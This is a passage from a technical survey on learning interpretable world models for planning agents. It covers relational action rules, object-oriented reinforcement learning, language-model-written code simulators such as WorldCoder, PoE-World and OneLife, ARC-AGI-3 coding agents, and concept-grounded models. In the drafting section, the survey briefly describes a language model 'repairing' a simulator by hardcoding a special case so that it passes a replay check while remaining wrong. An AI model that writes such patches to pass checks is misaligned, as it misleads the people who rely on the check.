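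Pasula and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics, where an agent earned reward for the average height of the blocks. An agent that did nothing earned 9.2, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. The agent with learned rules and learned predicates came close to the person's score. When the researchers removed the noise outcomes, or restricted the vocabulary to the traditional predicates of block-stacking problems, the agent did about as well as doing nothing. The training data were favourable because the simulator supplied exact facts and the researchers set up the starting states so that the action could change something in about half the examples.

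### Why rules about objects need few samples

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much less experience an agent needs with such rules. Their object-oriented Markov decision process represents the state as a set of objects, grouped into classes with attributes such as position. An action's effect depends on relations between objects, for instance whether a wall is directly east of a taxi. The rules apply to whole classes, so all walls behave alike.

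In the Taxi task, a taxi on a grid must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The DOORMAX algorithm describes each situation with seven yes-or-no facts: whether there is a wall to the north, south, east or west, whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. If the taxi moves east successfully in situation 1001001 and then in 1000001, the algorithm merges the two into 100\*001, where the asterisk means "irrelevant", because they differ only in the wall to the west. This is the same intersection as in the door example, except that it applies to absent facts as well as present ones. The algorithm stores situations in which an action had no effect in a separate list. When it cannot predict an outcome, it assumes the best possible reward, which leads the agent to try the action and find out.

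Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, which explores the same way but models the taxi's coordinates. They even gave Factored Rmax a diagram of which variables influence which. The table shows the average number of steps each agent took to learn the best policy from six test positions.

| Method | 5 × 5 grid, 500 states | 10 × 10 grid, 7,200 states |
|---|---|---|
| DOORMAX | 529 | 821 |
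| Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 |

Factored Rmax has to learn the effect of each wall separately because it represents a wall as an exception at certain coordinates, whereas DOORMAX learns about walls once. Each time a known effect occurs in a situation that its current condition doesn't match, DOORMAX changes at least one of the condition's seven entries to an asterisk, so this can happen at most seven times. For $n$ facts and $k$ different effects of one type, Diuk and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most $nk + k + 1$ corrections per action and attribute. With seven facts and one effect, moving east needs at most nine corrections on a grid of any size. The bound doesn't count actions that change nothing, and in the worst case an agent could fail a very large number of times before it first sees an effect.

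The designers contributed a good deal by choosing the seven facts. The proof also requires a deterministic environment. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) extends the approach to random effects, but its algorithm learns only their probabilities, and someone must supply the conditions and possible effects beforehand.

### Logical rules above neural controllers

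An action may have more than one set of preconditions. For example, a robot can enter a room through an open corridor or by unlocking a door. Keeping only the facts common to one success of each kind would wrongly discard both the corridor and the key. Inductive logic programming avoids this by searching for a set of alternative rules. Given background facts and positive and negative examples, it looks for rules that imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

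Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, used it to learn a transition model for a robot in a grid of 16 rooms, some with coloured keys and some behind locks. Their system learned these preconditions for reaching room *Y* from room *X*:

- The robot can reach *Y* if an open corridor connects *X* and *Y*.
- The robot can reach *Y* if a lock of colour *C* separates *X* and *Y* and the robot has a key of colour *C*.

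It also learned two effects of reaching a room. The robot has then visited that room, and if the room contains a key of colour *C*, the robot has that key.

The system starts with the most general rule, that the robot reaches any room it tries to reach. When the robot succeeds in a way no current rule explains, the system adds a new rule by attaching conditions to the general one. When a rule predicts success but the robot fails, the system narrows that rule. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, then adjusts weights that select among the candidate rules.

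A high-level agent chooses which room to visit next, and neural networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning steer the robot there. The high-level agent is Dyna-style, meaning it alternates between real episodes and episodes simulated with these rules, so the rules influence its choice of room only indirectly. They do not affect how the robot moves across a room.

With the rules, the agent needed about 40% less experience than a hierarchical agent without them, and about 30% less than an earlier symbolic method called SDRL. In a second task, a simulated robot had to visit coloured circles in an order it didn't know. The system learned that yellow is reachable only after red, and black only after grey, and again learned about 40% faster than the hierarchical agent. The rules also carried over to new maps. On a larger map with a misleading lock, the agent succeeded within 100 episodes,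 while the hierarchical agent had not succeeded after 200.

Xu and Fekri assume the rules are inherently readable and did not test this on people. Reading the rules does reveal that the robot can hold only one key at a time, yet none of the printed rules makes it lose the first key when it picks up a second. A planner using only these rules could send the robot to collect both keys before opening either lock.

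### Learning rules during interaction

In many environments, an action's effects depend on the circumstances. Wiping a plate cleans it unless the sponge is dirty, and also knocks off a can if one is standing on the plate. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, a system that learns both kinds of exception while it acts. For each fact an action might change, OHCAM starts with three guesses: the action never changes it, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It adds conditions one at a time, and only when the data count against the simpler guesses. A wrong prediction lowers a guess's score but doesn't eliminate it, so one misread fact doesn't permanently rule out a correct guess.

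OHCAM also chooses its own experiments. It simulates short sequences of actions, finds the one for which its current guesses differ most, and carries out the first step of that sequence. In the door example, it would try the key with the light off.

After OHCAM had taken 100 actions, a standard planner using its learned rules solved between 96% and 100% of new, harder problems in five of six test domains, and 70% in the sixth. OLAM, an earlier system that also chooses its own actions but cannot represent exceptions, solved 20% in one domain and none in the others. Conditional-SAM, a cautious learner trained on demonstrations from a planner that had the true rules, matched OHCAM in two domains but solved only 10% and 0% in the two hardest, because it kept too many unnecessary conditions in its rules. Jewett and colleagues also ran OHCAM on a real robot arm whose observations were wrong about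 5% of the time. After 250 actions in each of two tasks, it solved all 15 test problems. In both the test domains and the robot tasks, people had supplied the predicates and the list of actions, so OHCAM had to learn only the rules relating them.

SCOPE, which Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested in simulated homes, mainly extends the agent's list of facts about the current scene and does not learn action rules from scratch. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes the objects and facts in the scene in PDDL and proposes a plan. A conventional program then checks the plan against the action rules and reports any unmet preconditions. If the plan passes this check but fails in the simulator, SCOPE treats the failure as evidence that a fact is missing or wrong, for instance that an object cannot be grasped, and revises the list. It also records which preconditions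 and facts tend to cause trouble, for use in later tasks.

In simple scenes where new kinds of objects and dependencies kept appearing, SCOPE completed 87.6% of tasks. NESYC, which relies on a classical planner, completed 56.3%, and ISR-LLM, which uses symbolic checks only to repair plans, 58.1%. When nothing changed unexpectedly, NESYC did slightly better than SCOPE, 90.1% to 88.2%. SCOPE's lists contained only about two-thirds of the relevant facts in the simple scenes, but this was enough for a classical planner to find a valid plan in 95.8% of tasks. Because the vision-language model proposes the plans, the symbolic record can show why a plan should work but not why the model chose it over another.

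### Motion, missing predicates and exceptions

Action rules describe the states before and after an action, but not the motion between them. Researchers usually leave the motion to separate controllers, as Xu and Fekri did, but what a predicate means can then depend on what the controller can do. In their circles task, two circles count as "connected" if the robot can get from one to the other in fewer than 300 steps, so a better controller could make two circles connected without any change in the room.

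A learner also cannot express a rule if it lacks the necessary predicates. For example, it needs a predicate for height to express that tall stacks tend to fall. Pasula and colleagues built new predicates from existing ones, and *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) applies the same idea to models that an agent keeps revising. Other researchers try to learn the predicates from images. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) handles a related case, in which the learner never observes some of the predicates or some of the objects involved in an action. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) handles partly visible states by requiring the facts inferred at each step to be consistent with the learned rules over time.

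Exceptions make rules harder to learn because they increase the number of possible conditions. If an effect may depend on 15 facts, and each can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, that effect has over 14 million possible conditions. OHCAM keeps the search manageable by starting with short conditions. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) instead divides a building task into small concepts, such as what counts as a tower. It learns them in a fixed order, and later rules can refer to earlier ones. A person has to choose the concepts and their order.

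Some regularities don't fit the rule format. In a delivery problem that Pasula and colleagues studied, a driver who walks somewhere will occasionally get lost and end up at a random neighbouring location. This takes one sentence in English, but their notation required a separate rule for every starting point, with an outcome for every neighbour. A few lines of ordinary code could express it, and some systems, such as TheoryCoder, write transition functions in Python.

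## Can a language model write the environment model as program code?

Program code is more flexible than action rules, but it can also express countless wrong models, so searching blindly for a good program would take far too long. Large language models make the search practical because they have learned from huge amounts of code and can usually propose a plausible program straight away.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish two ways of using a language model for prediction. The language model can serve as the transition model, a very large neural network that generates a description of the next state whenever the agent considers an action. Or it can write a program that makes all later predictions, in which case the transition model is a text file that a person can read and edit.

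### Drafting, replaying and repairing

Suppose a language model receives a few recorded seconds of flight from the drone that follows a target. It might draft this function:

```python
def next_state(gap, altitude, action):
    if action == "descend":
        return gap - 6, altitude - 5
    if action == "level":
        return gap - 3, altitude
    return gap, altitude + 5
```

A checking program then replays the recorded flights. For each second, it passes the state and action to the function and compares the result with the recorded next state. Suppose the drone descended from 3 metres and landed. The next record shows 0 metres, but the function returns −2. The language model receives this mismatch and revises the code, perhaps replacing `altitude - 5` with `max(0, altitude - 5)`. This repeats until the function reproduces the records or the budget runs out. A planner then searches with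 the function as it would with any other transition model, and any new mismatch during flight starts another round of repairs.

A bad repair can also pass the replay. The language model could instead have added a line that returns 0 whenever the altitude is 3 and the action is descend. The function would pass the replay but fail the first time the drone descended from 2 metres.

### From WorldCoder to board games

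Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built one of the first complete agents of this kind, WorldCoder, in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes Python code for the state, actions, transition function and reward function. The agent can then make predictions by running the code, without calling the language model again.

Nicola Dainese and colleagues treated writing the program as a search problem in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). Their language model edits a Python class called "Environment", and a search procedure keeps the versions that best fit the recorded steps, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). The finished code ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for each prediction. When the code was accurate, a planner using it did as well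 as one using the real environment.

Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues applied the idea to games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). Their language model receives the rules in words and some example games, and writes a simulator that should pass unit tests made from those examples. The agent uses the simulator to choose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The language model also writes a value function for positions where the search has to stop and, for games with hidden information, a function that infers what the player cannot see. Starting from written rules is easier than starting from experience alone. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines how an agent can lose games even when its simulator passes its tests.

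TheoryCoder, from *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), combines code with action rules. A classical planner uses general rules in PDDL to outline a plan, and a second planner searches a Python transition model for the individual moves that carry out each step. When the Python model makes a wrong prediction, the language model revises it. An engineer wrote the PDDL rules for the original system, but its successor, in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), generates them as well. Li and colleagues also list Agent2World among the systems that represent environments as executable code, for both physical settings and abstract ones such as planning problems.

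### Why one large program breaks down

WorldCoder and the system of Dainese and colleagues each write a single program for the whole environment. Even wind would cause trouble for such a program. If gusts affect how far the drone sinks, a descent from 56 metres might end at 51 metres on one flight and at 50 on another. If a function returns only one answer, no repair can make it match both records.

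Size causes a second problem. A video game may have dozens of mechanisms, and the language model has to get all of them right in one program. If one part is wrong, the agent cannot trust that part less while keeping the rest.

In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders and avoids skulls to collect a key. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines. It let the explorer fly around the map and included an ability to fire bullets, which doesn't exist in the game.

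### Multiplying the predictions of small programs

PoE-World, their alternative, has the language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. One program might set the player's velocity when the player walks left on a platform, while another says that touching a skull is fatal. "PoE" stands for "product of experts", because the system multiplies the programs' predictions:

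$$p(o' \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the program's weight. The system applies the formula separately to each property of each object, such as the player's horizontal velocity.

The language model writes ordinary deterministic Python programs, and PoE-World turns their output into probabilities. It puts most of the probability on the value that a program sets and spreads the rest over the others. When a program's condition doesn't hold, every value gets the same probability.

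Suppose the horizontal velocity can be −1, 0 or +1. One program predicts that pressing "right" moves the player right, and another predicts that a wall on the right stops the player. The table shows what happens when the player presses "right" while standing against a wall.

| Next velocity | "Moves right" | "The wall blocks" | Product, both weights 1 | Product, wall program's weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
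| −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.486 | 0.945 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.486 | 0.052 |

With equal weights, the model predicts that the player is as likely to stay still as to move right. Giving the wall program a weight of 2 squares its probabilities before the multiplication. For a velocity of 0, the product is then 0.05 × 0.90² = 0.0405, and dividing by the total for all three values, 0.0429, gives a probability of 0.945. Away from the wall, the wall program gives each value a probability of one third. This scales every row equally, so the prediction matches the first program's, a 90% chance of moving right.

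PoE-World finds the weights that make the recorded observations most probable. Each record of a player stuck against a wall tends to raise the wall program's weight. A program about bullets that never appear would get a low weight, and PoE-World deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold. It also learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system a demonstration of less than a minute of play in each of two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The demonstrations showed how things move but not how to win, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge earned no points. The agent could then take up to 3,000 further steps before it was evaluated. The researchers also changed both games, for example by giving Pong three balls and three opponents, without providing new demonstrations.

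| Agent | Pong | Rearranged Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method that collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge, although its planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts on the original level and four of nine on the rearranged one. In Pong, the agent still lost heavily, with a score of −12.3. PPO, the model-free algorithm, eventually played far better, but needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's learned model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

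Removing the hard constraints reduced the planner's successes on the original level from five of nine to two of nine, but barely changed its prediction accuracy. The researchers suspect that the constraints keep bad predictions usable over a long rollout without correcting them.

### Laws with conditions, from a single life

PoE-World still depended on its designers to indicate what to look for. According to *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), PoE-World uses over 30 program generators with prompts written for particular game mechanisms. The paper's system, OneLife, uses a single general prompt and learns from one episode without any goal or reward.

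The test environment is Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies while creatures move around at random. The test uses a rebuilt version of the game that describes its entire state in structured text. Learning proceeds in three stages.

1. A language model plays one episode, with instructions to discover as many mechanisms as possible. It knows the genre, for instance that hostile creatures may exist, but not specific rules such as "zombies chase players".
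2. The system compares each state with the next. For every attribute that changed, a language model writes a law with a condition and an effect. A fight might produce one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement.
3. An optimiser fits a weight to each law, so that laws with poor predictions lose influence.

As in PoE-World, the final prediction is a weighted product, but it includes only laws whose conditions hold and that describe the attribute being predicted. A law's effect can also be a probability distribution, such as one over the next positions of a zombie that roughly follows the player.

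Khan and colleagues tested whether the model could pick the real next state out of seven to eleven candidates. They created false candidates that broke a rule of the game, for instance by letting the player make a stone pickaxe without the materials.

| Method | Real state ranked first |
|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's method of fitting weights | 10.8% |
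| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% |

OneLife also did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to irrelevant programs, which in PoE-World contribute uniform predictions to attributes they don't describe. But an exactly uniform prediction cancels out of the product, as it did for the absent wall, so this explanation is probably incomplete. The absolute result is modest, since the model ranked a false state first more than four times out of five.

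In a planning test, the researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks and simulated them in the learned model. For example, one task was to defeat two zombies, and the plans were to fight immediately or to make a sword first. The simulations, which averaged about 18 steps, correctly predicted the better plan for all three tasks. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

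### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

Language models can also write the wrong physics. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, used six code-writing systems, including WorldCoder, PoE-World and Lehrach and colleagues' method, to model a two-link robot arm. The programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point on a plane. None of the programs that ran used a sine or cosine, although the fingertip's position depends on the joint angles.

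VisualPatchWorld divides the work. The language model proposes six programs that differ in their structure, with named constants left open. An optimiser fits the constants to recorded motion, and the system keeps the program with the smallest error over five-step rollouts on data that it held back. With a language model called Qwen3.5, the winning program for the arm computed the horizontal position of the fingertip as

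$$x = x_0 + \ell_1\cos\theta_1 + \ell_2\cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2),$$

where $x_0$ is the position of the base, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the links and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the angles of the joints. The fitted lengths were within 3% of the true 0.12 metres. A planner using this program reached its target in 83.6% of trials, compared with 49.6% for the best of the other systems.

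As with SINDy's library of terms, fitting cannot add a mechanism that no candidate contains. Another language model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the rotating links, and its planner did no better than one whose model predicted that nothing would ever change. Success rose to 84.4% after the researchers had Qwen3-Coder first list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics and then draw on that list.

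After further rounds of revision, including contact-physics code that the language model wrote and tested beforehand, VisualPatchWorld averaged 91.8% across four control tasks, compared with 96.2% for the same planner with the true simulator. Some of the improvement came from a single readable line that limited how far the arm's elbow could bend. Two programs for the arm had nearly identical constants, but only one had this limit, and adding it to the other raised its success to the ceiling. The limit hardly affected the prediction error because the recorded arm rarely bent that far.

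### Learning the rules of unknown games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in 2026, tests agents on short, abstract, turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. The main score compares the number of actions an agent needs for each completed level with a human baseline, so unnecessary experiments lower the score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often recognized what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

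In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a workspace for building a Python model of each game. The agent fills in templates for the transition function, for reconstructing and drawing the state, and for planning. A checking program replays every earlier attempt and compares the model's output with the recorded screens. Between levels, the agent is told to simplify its code. It can also submit a plan to a program that executes the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

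With GPT-5.5, the agent averaged 58.12% on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.29% and completed eight. Results varied widely between games. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent used 1,586 actions without finishing the first level. In another, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 57.8% with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it.

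*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) addresses this weakness by directing the agent's experiments. Alongside the Python model, the agent keeps plain-English notes on unconfirmed ideas and a table of what each action has done to each type of object. The public games are deterministic, so if the same action has had different effects in what looks like the same situation, the model must be missing a condition.

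Suppose the agent has clicked six blue tiles, and five turned red while one in a corner did nothing. The system looks for a property that separates the outcomes, here the corner, and gives each group a priority of

$$1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of observations}}.$$

The five ordinary tiles get 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, and the single corner tile gets 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, so clicking another corner tile is the more useful experiment.

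With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World averaged 84.3% on the public games and completed 21 of them. Rodionov's first agent averaged 63.7% in the same comparison. With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World averaged 78.4% with its table of effects and 58.2% without it. In the nine games where removing the table changed how far the agent got, the agent discovered 449 different effects without the table and 920 with it. Both versions wrote correct code for nearly everything they discovered, so finding the evidence was harder than writing the code.

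Courtis and colleagues also compared WorldCoder with OPINE-World on eight simpler puzzle tasks from WorldCoder's original domains, using a weaker language model, GPT-6 Luna, for both systems. OPINE-World mastered all eight tasks. WorldCoder's planner ran out of time on two, and WorldCoder never mastered a third. In a task with a locked door, WorldCoder took 2.45 times the minimum number of actions in its first episode, compared with 1.06 times for OPINE-World.

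### Does the explicit model help?

These agents combine several ingredients, so their scores don't show how much the code itself contributes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first had to maintain a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a runnable model and planner, the third received regular instructions to simplify them, and the fourth added a fixed code structure and exact replay checks. All four could write and run temporary scripts. The table gives their average percentage scores on the 25 public games.

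| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and code | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

By itself, requiring code helped in only one of the four settings, and both GPT-5.5 agents did better without the requirement. Simplification improved the code-writing agent in every setting except the weakest. The version with replay checks always performed best, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times the computing resources of the text version. It also had templates and supporting programs that the others lacked, so the checks may not account for all of its advantage.

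Each version played each game only once, so most of the smaller gaps in the table could be luck. In one case, a game's score fell from 100% to 5% between versions, which by itself moves the average by almost four points. The choice of language model and reasoning effort usually mattered more than the choice of version.

Rodionov then tested the text and replay versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort, both completed all 183 levels. The text version scored 96.0% and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The replay version scored 98.8% and used even fewer actions, but cost more than three times as much. A strong enough language model therefore does not need to maintain a program to solve these games. Checking predictions against the record seems to help a little, and more when the model has less time to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games,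 so it may have encountered them in training.

A later test used games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% without being required to write a program, when its hidden reasoning carried over from one action to the next. When only the visible notes it chose to keep carried over, its best score was 62.7%. Losing its reasoning had also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. That model scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the model's score.

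GPT-6 Astra produced symbolic models without being asked to. Its notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When it could run programs, it wrote maze solvers and a model of moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. But its best scores depended on reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can see, so the notes are at most a partial explanation of its moves.

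On such tasks, a maintained program is therefore more useful for inspection than for performance, and inspection is of little use unless the program determines the agent's choices. In Lehrach and colleagues' design it does, because a tree search runs on the generated code. Rodionov's agents could ignore their planner and choose an action directly, so even a perfect Python model might not explain a particular move.

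Once written, code can also be much faster to use than a language model. *From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents PlaySmith, which builds a Python model and controller for browser games and then plays without calling a language model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model for both methods, PlaySmith outscored direct play in all eight games and took 0.29 seconds per step instead of 4.5.

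### Is long generated code still readable?

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge consists of small programs totaling more than 4,000 lines. Each program is easy to read, and a person can correct one without changing the others. Predicting the next frame by hand is harder, because the reader has to find every program whose condition holds and then multiply their weighted predictions. OneLife shortens this task by leaving out laws that don't apply, but the reader still needs the fitted weights when the remaining laws make conflicting predictions. In Lipton's terms, both models are easier to read in part than to simulate or to read as a whole.

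Simplification is meant to keep the whole model small. Rodionov's agents receive one light request to simplify during the first level. In later levels they receive four, three about the rules and objects of the game and one about the planner. They are asked to replace special cases with shared rules and to keep the details of a particular level separate from the general mechanics. For the drone, this would mean replacing the line about descending from exactly 3 metres with the general rule that altitude cannot fall below zero. The general rule is easier to read and more likely to hold in new situations. Pasula and colleagues penalised long sets of rules for the same reason.

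The replay version of the agent may patch parts of the screen that its rules can't explain. As a further safeguard, the checking program reports every patch as a warning, so a reader can see where the model reproduces the screen without explaining it.

A model with tidier-looking code can make less accurate predictions. Courtis and colleagues compared ways of organising the Python model for one game, using the same recorded experience each time. Putting the rules for each type of object in a separate class gave the least accurate predictions on new situations. Many effects involved several objects, so they didn't belong to any single class. The most accurate models kept a separate record for each object but computed the interactions together.

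Rodionov measured how simplification affected scores and costs, but not whether people found the simplified code easier to follow. Readability also depends on what the names in the code refer to. PoE-World's programs can refer to a ladder or a skull only because a separate detector converts each frame into a list of labelled objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt that detector by hand for each of their two games.

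## Where do the symbols come from when the agent sees only images?

For most of the symbolic models described so far, people supplied the variables as measurements, predicates or labelled objects. A camera provides only pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, none of which is the drone's altitude. Grounding is the task of linking symbols to such raw observations.

Developers can name the concepts in advance and train a network to recognise them. They can also let a network learn its own symbols and try to name them afterwards, or train an ordinary black-box model and look for familiar concepts among its internal numbers.

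### Naming the concepts first

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM). In one of its test environments, Two Rooms, an agent on a grid must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the next room without touching lava. The researchers chose six concepts: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. Each can be true or false in each of the grid's 135 cells, so a full description of one image contains 810 facts.

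The encoder, a neural network, takes the pixels of one cell at a time and assigns each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The predictor then works out the next state by applying transition rules that the researchers wrote, so it contains no neural network and learns nothing. Under one rule, an agent that moves right will be in the next cell unless a wall or closed door blocks it. The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

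Ordinary logic allows only true and false, so gradient descent cannot adjust its values gradually. The researchers therefore replace it with arithmetic. "A and B" becomes $A \times B$, "not A" becomes $1 - A$, and "A or B" becomes $A + B - AB$. If the encoder gives 0.9 to "agent in cell 2" and 0.2 to "wall in cell 3", and the agent moves right, the predicted truth of "agent in cell 3" is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the encoder then gives "agent in cell 3" a value near 1 for the next image, training lowers the value for the wall and raises the earlier value for the agent. The encoder can therefore learn what a wall looks like without labelled examples.

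Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{spec}} + L_{\text{cons}} + L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{H}}$$

- $L_{\text{spec}}$ uses the only labels. Each recorded trajectory in Two Rooms has three, which state whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The model's own value for "eventually at the goal" is $1 - \prod_t (1 - v_t)$, where $v_t$ is the truth of "at the goal" at step $t$.
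- $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises broken constraints, such as "there is exactly one agent" or "if the agent tries to move but stays where it is, and no door is in the way, the next cell is a wall".
- $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises differences between the predicted state and the state that the encoder finds in the next image.
- $L_{\text{H}}$ discourages values close to 0 or 1 early in training, so that the encoder doesn't commit itself too soon. Its weight $\lambda$ falls to zero by the halfway point.

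The constraints can also train the encoder incorrectly. An "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the encoder could satisfy the constraint about walls by never recognising an agent. To prevent this, the researchers stop the gradient from flowing into the "if" part, so the constraint can only change what the encoder recognises as a wall.

They measured recognition with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none. With 3,200 training trajectories, CGWM scored 1.00 in Two Rooms. It scored 0.25 without the gradient block and 0.63 without the fourth term. The full CGWM still scored 0.98 with only 50 trajectories, which provided 150 yes-or-no labels. An earlier method, NeSy-MM, received the same rules and labels but reached only 0.78 with all 3,200 trajectories, so good rules also need a suitable training method.

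### Planning with rules that people supplied

To plan, CGWM reads the first image and then works only with predicted states. A plan is a table of numbers with one row per time step and one column per action. The predictor simulates the plan and computes how true "the agent eventually reaches the goal" is, as a matter of degree. Gradient ascent then adjusts the numbers to increase that value. The planner improves 128 plans in parallel, adding random noise to help them escape dead ends, and executes the best one.

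Andreoni and colleagues compared CGWM with a purely neural model from *LeWorldModel* (2026). LeWorldModel encodes an image as a vector and learns to predict the vector of the next image, without reconstructing the pixels. For this comparison, they gave LeWorldModel a separate vector for each grid cell, a reward signal at every frame, and a fresh image after every five actions. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

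| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door, no lava | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Two Rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100.0 | 3.6 |

In Ice Slider, the agent slides in the chosen direction until a rock or the edge of the grid stops it. Neither model had trained with the door that keeps opening and closing.

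The 94.9% measures the benefit of being able to edit a transition model while keeping the trained encoder. These results do not show that CGWM is better at learning how an environment works, because the researchers gave it complete and exact rules and it learned only to recognise the concepts, while LeWorldModel had to learn the dynamics from images. When the door changed, people rewrote CGWM's transition rules, since it could not have discovered the new rule by itself. They could not do the same for LeWorldModel, which had been trained only on doors that stay open.

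CGWM is one of the few agents whose predictions and goals are both readable. Each state it imagines is a list of named facts, and a logical formula replaces the reward function, although people wrote this formula rather than the agent learning it from their preferences. In the standard version of Two Rooms with lava, CGWM failed on 3.7% of problems. Its concepts and rules were almost perfect there, so the search must have caused most of these failures. Consistent with this, they occurred mainly on problems that needed long plans.

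The test environments also make grounding easier. They are deterministic, and a single image shows everything relevant. Each object fits exactly into one grid cell, so the encoder doesn't have to find the boundaries between objects.

### Letting a network invent the symbols

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, built a system called LatPlan that doesn't need concepts chosen in advance. It receives unlabeled pairs of images showing a scene before and after an action. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short string of bits. LatPlan treats each bit as a proposition, learns action rules over the bits in PDDL, and passes them to a standard planner. Asai and Fukunaga tested it on images of the 8-puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut.

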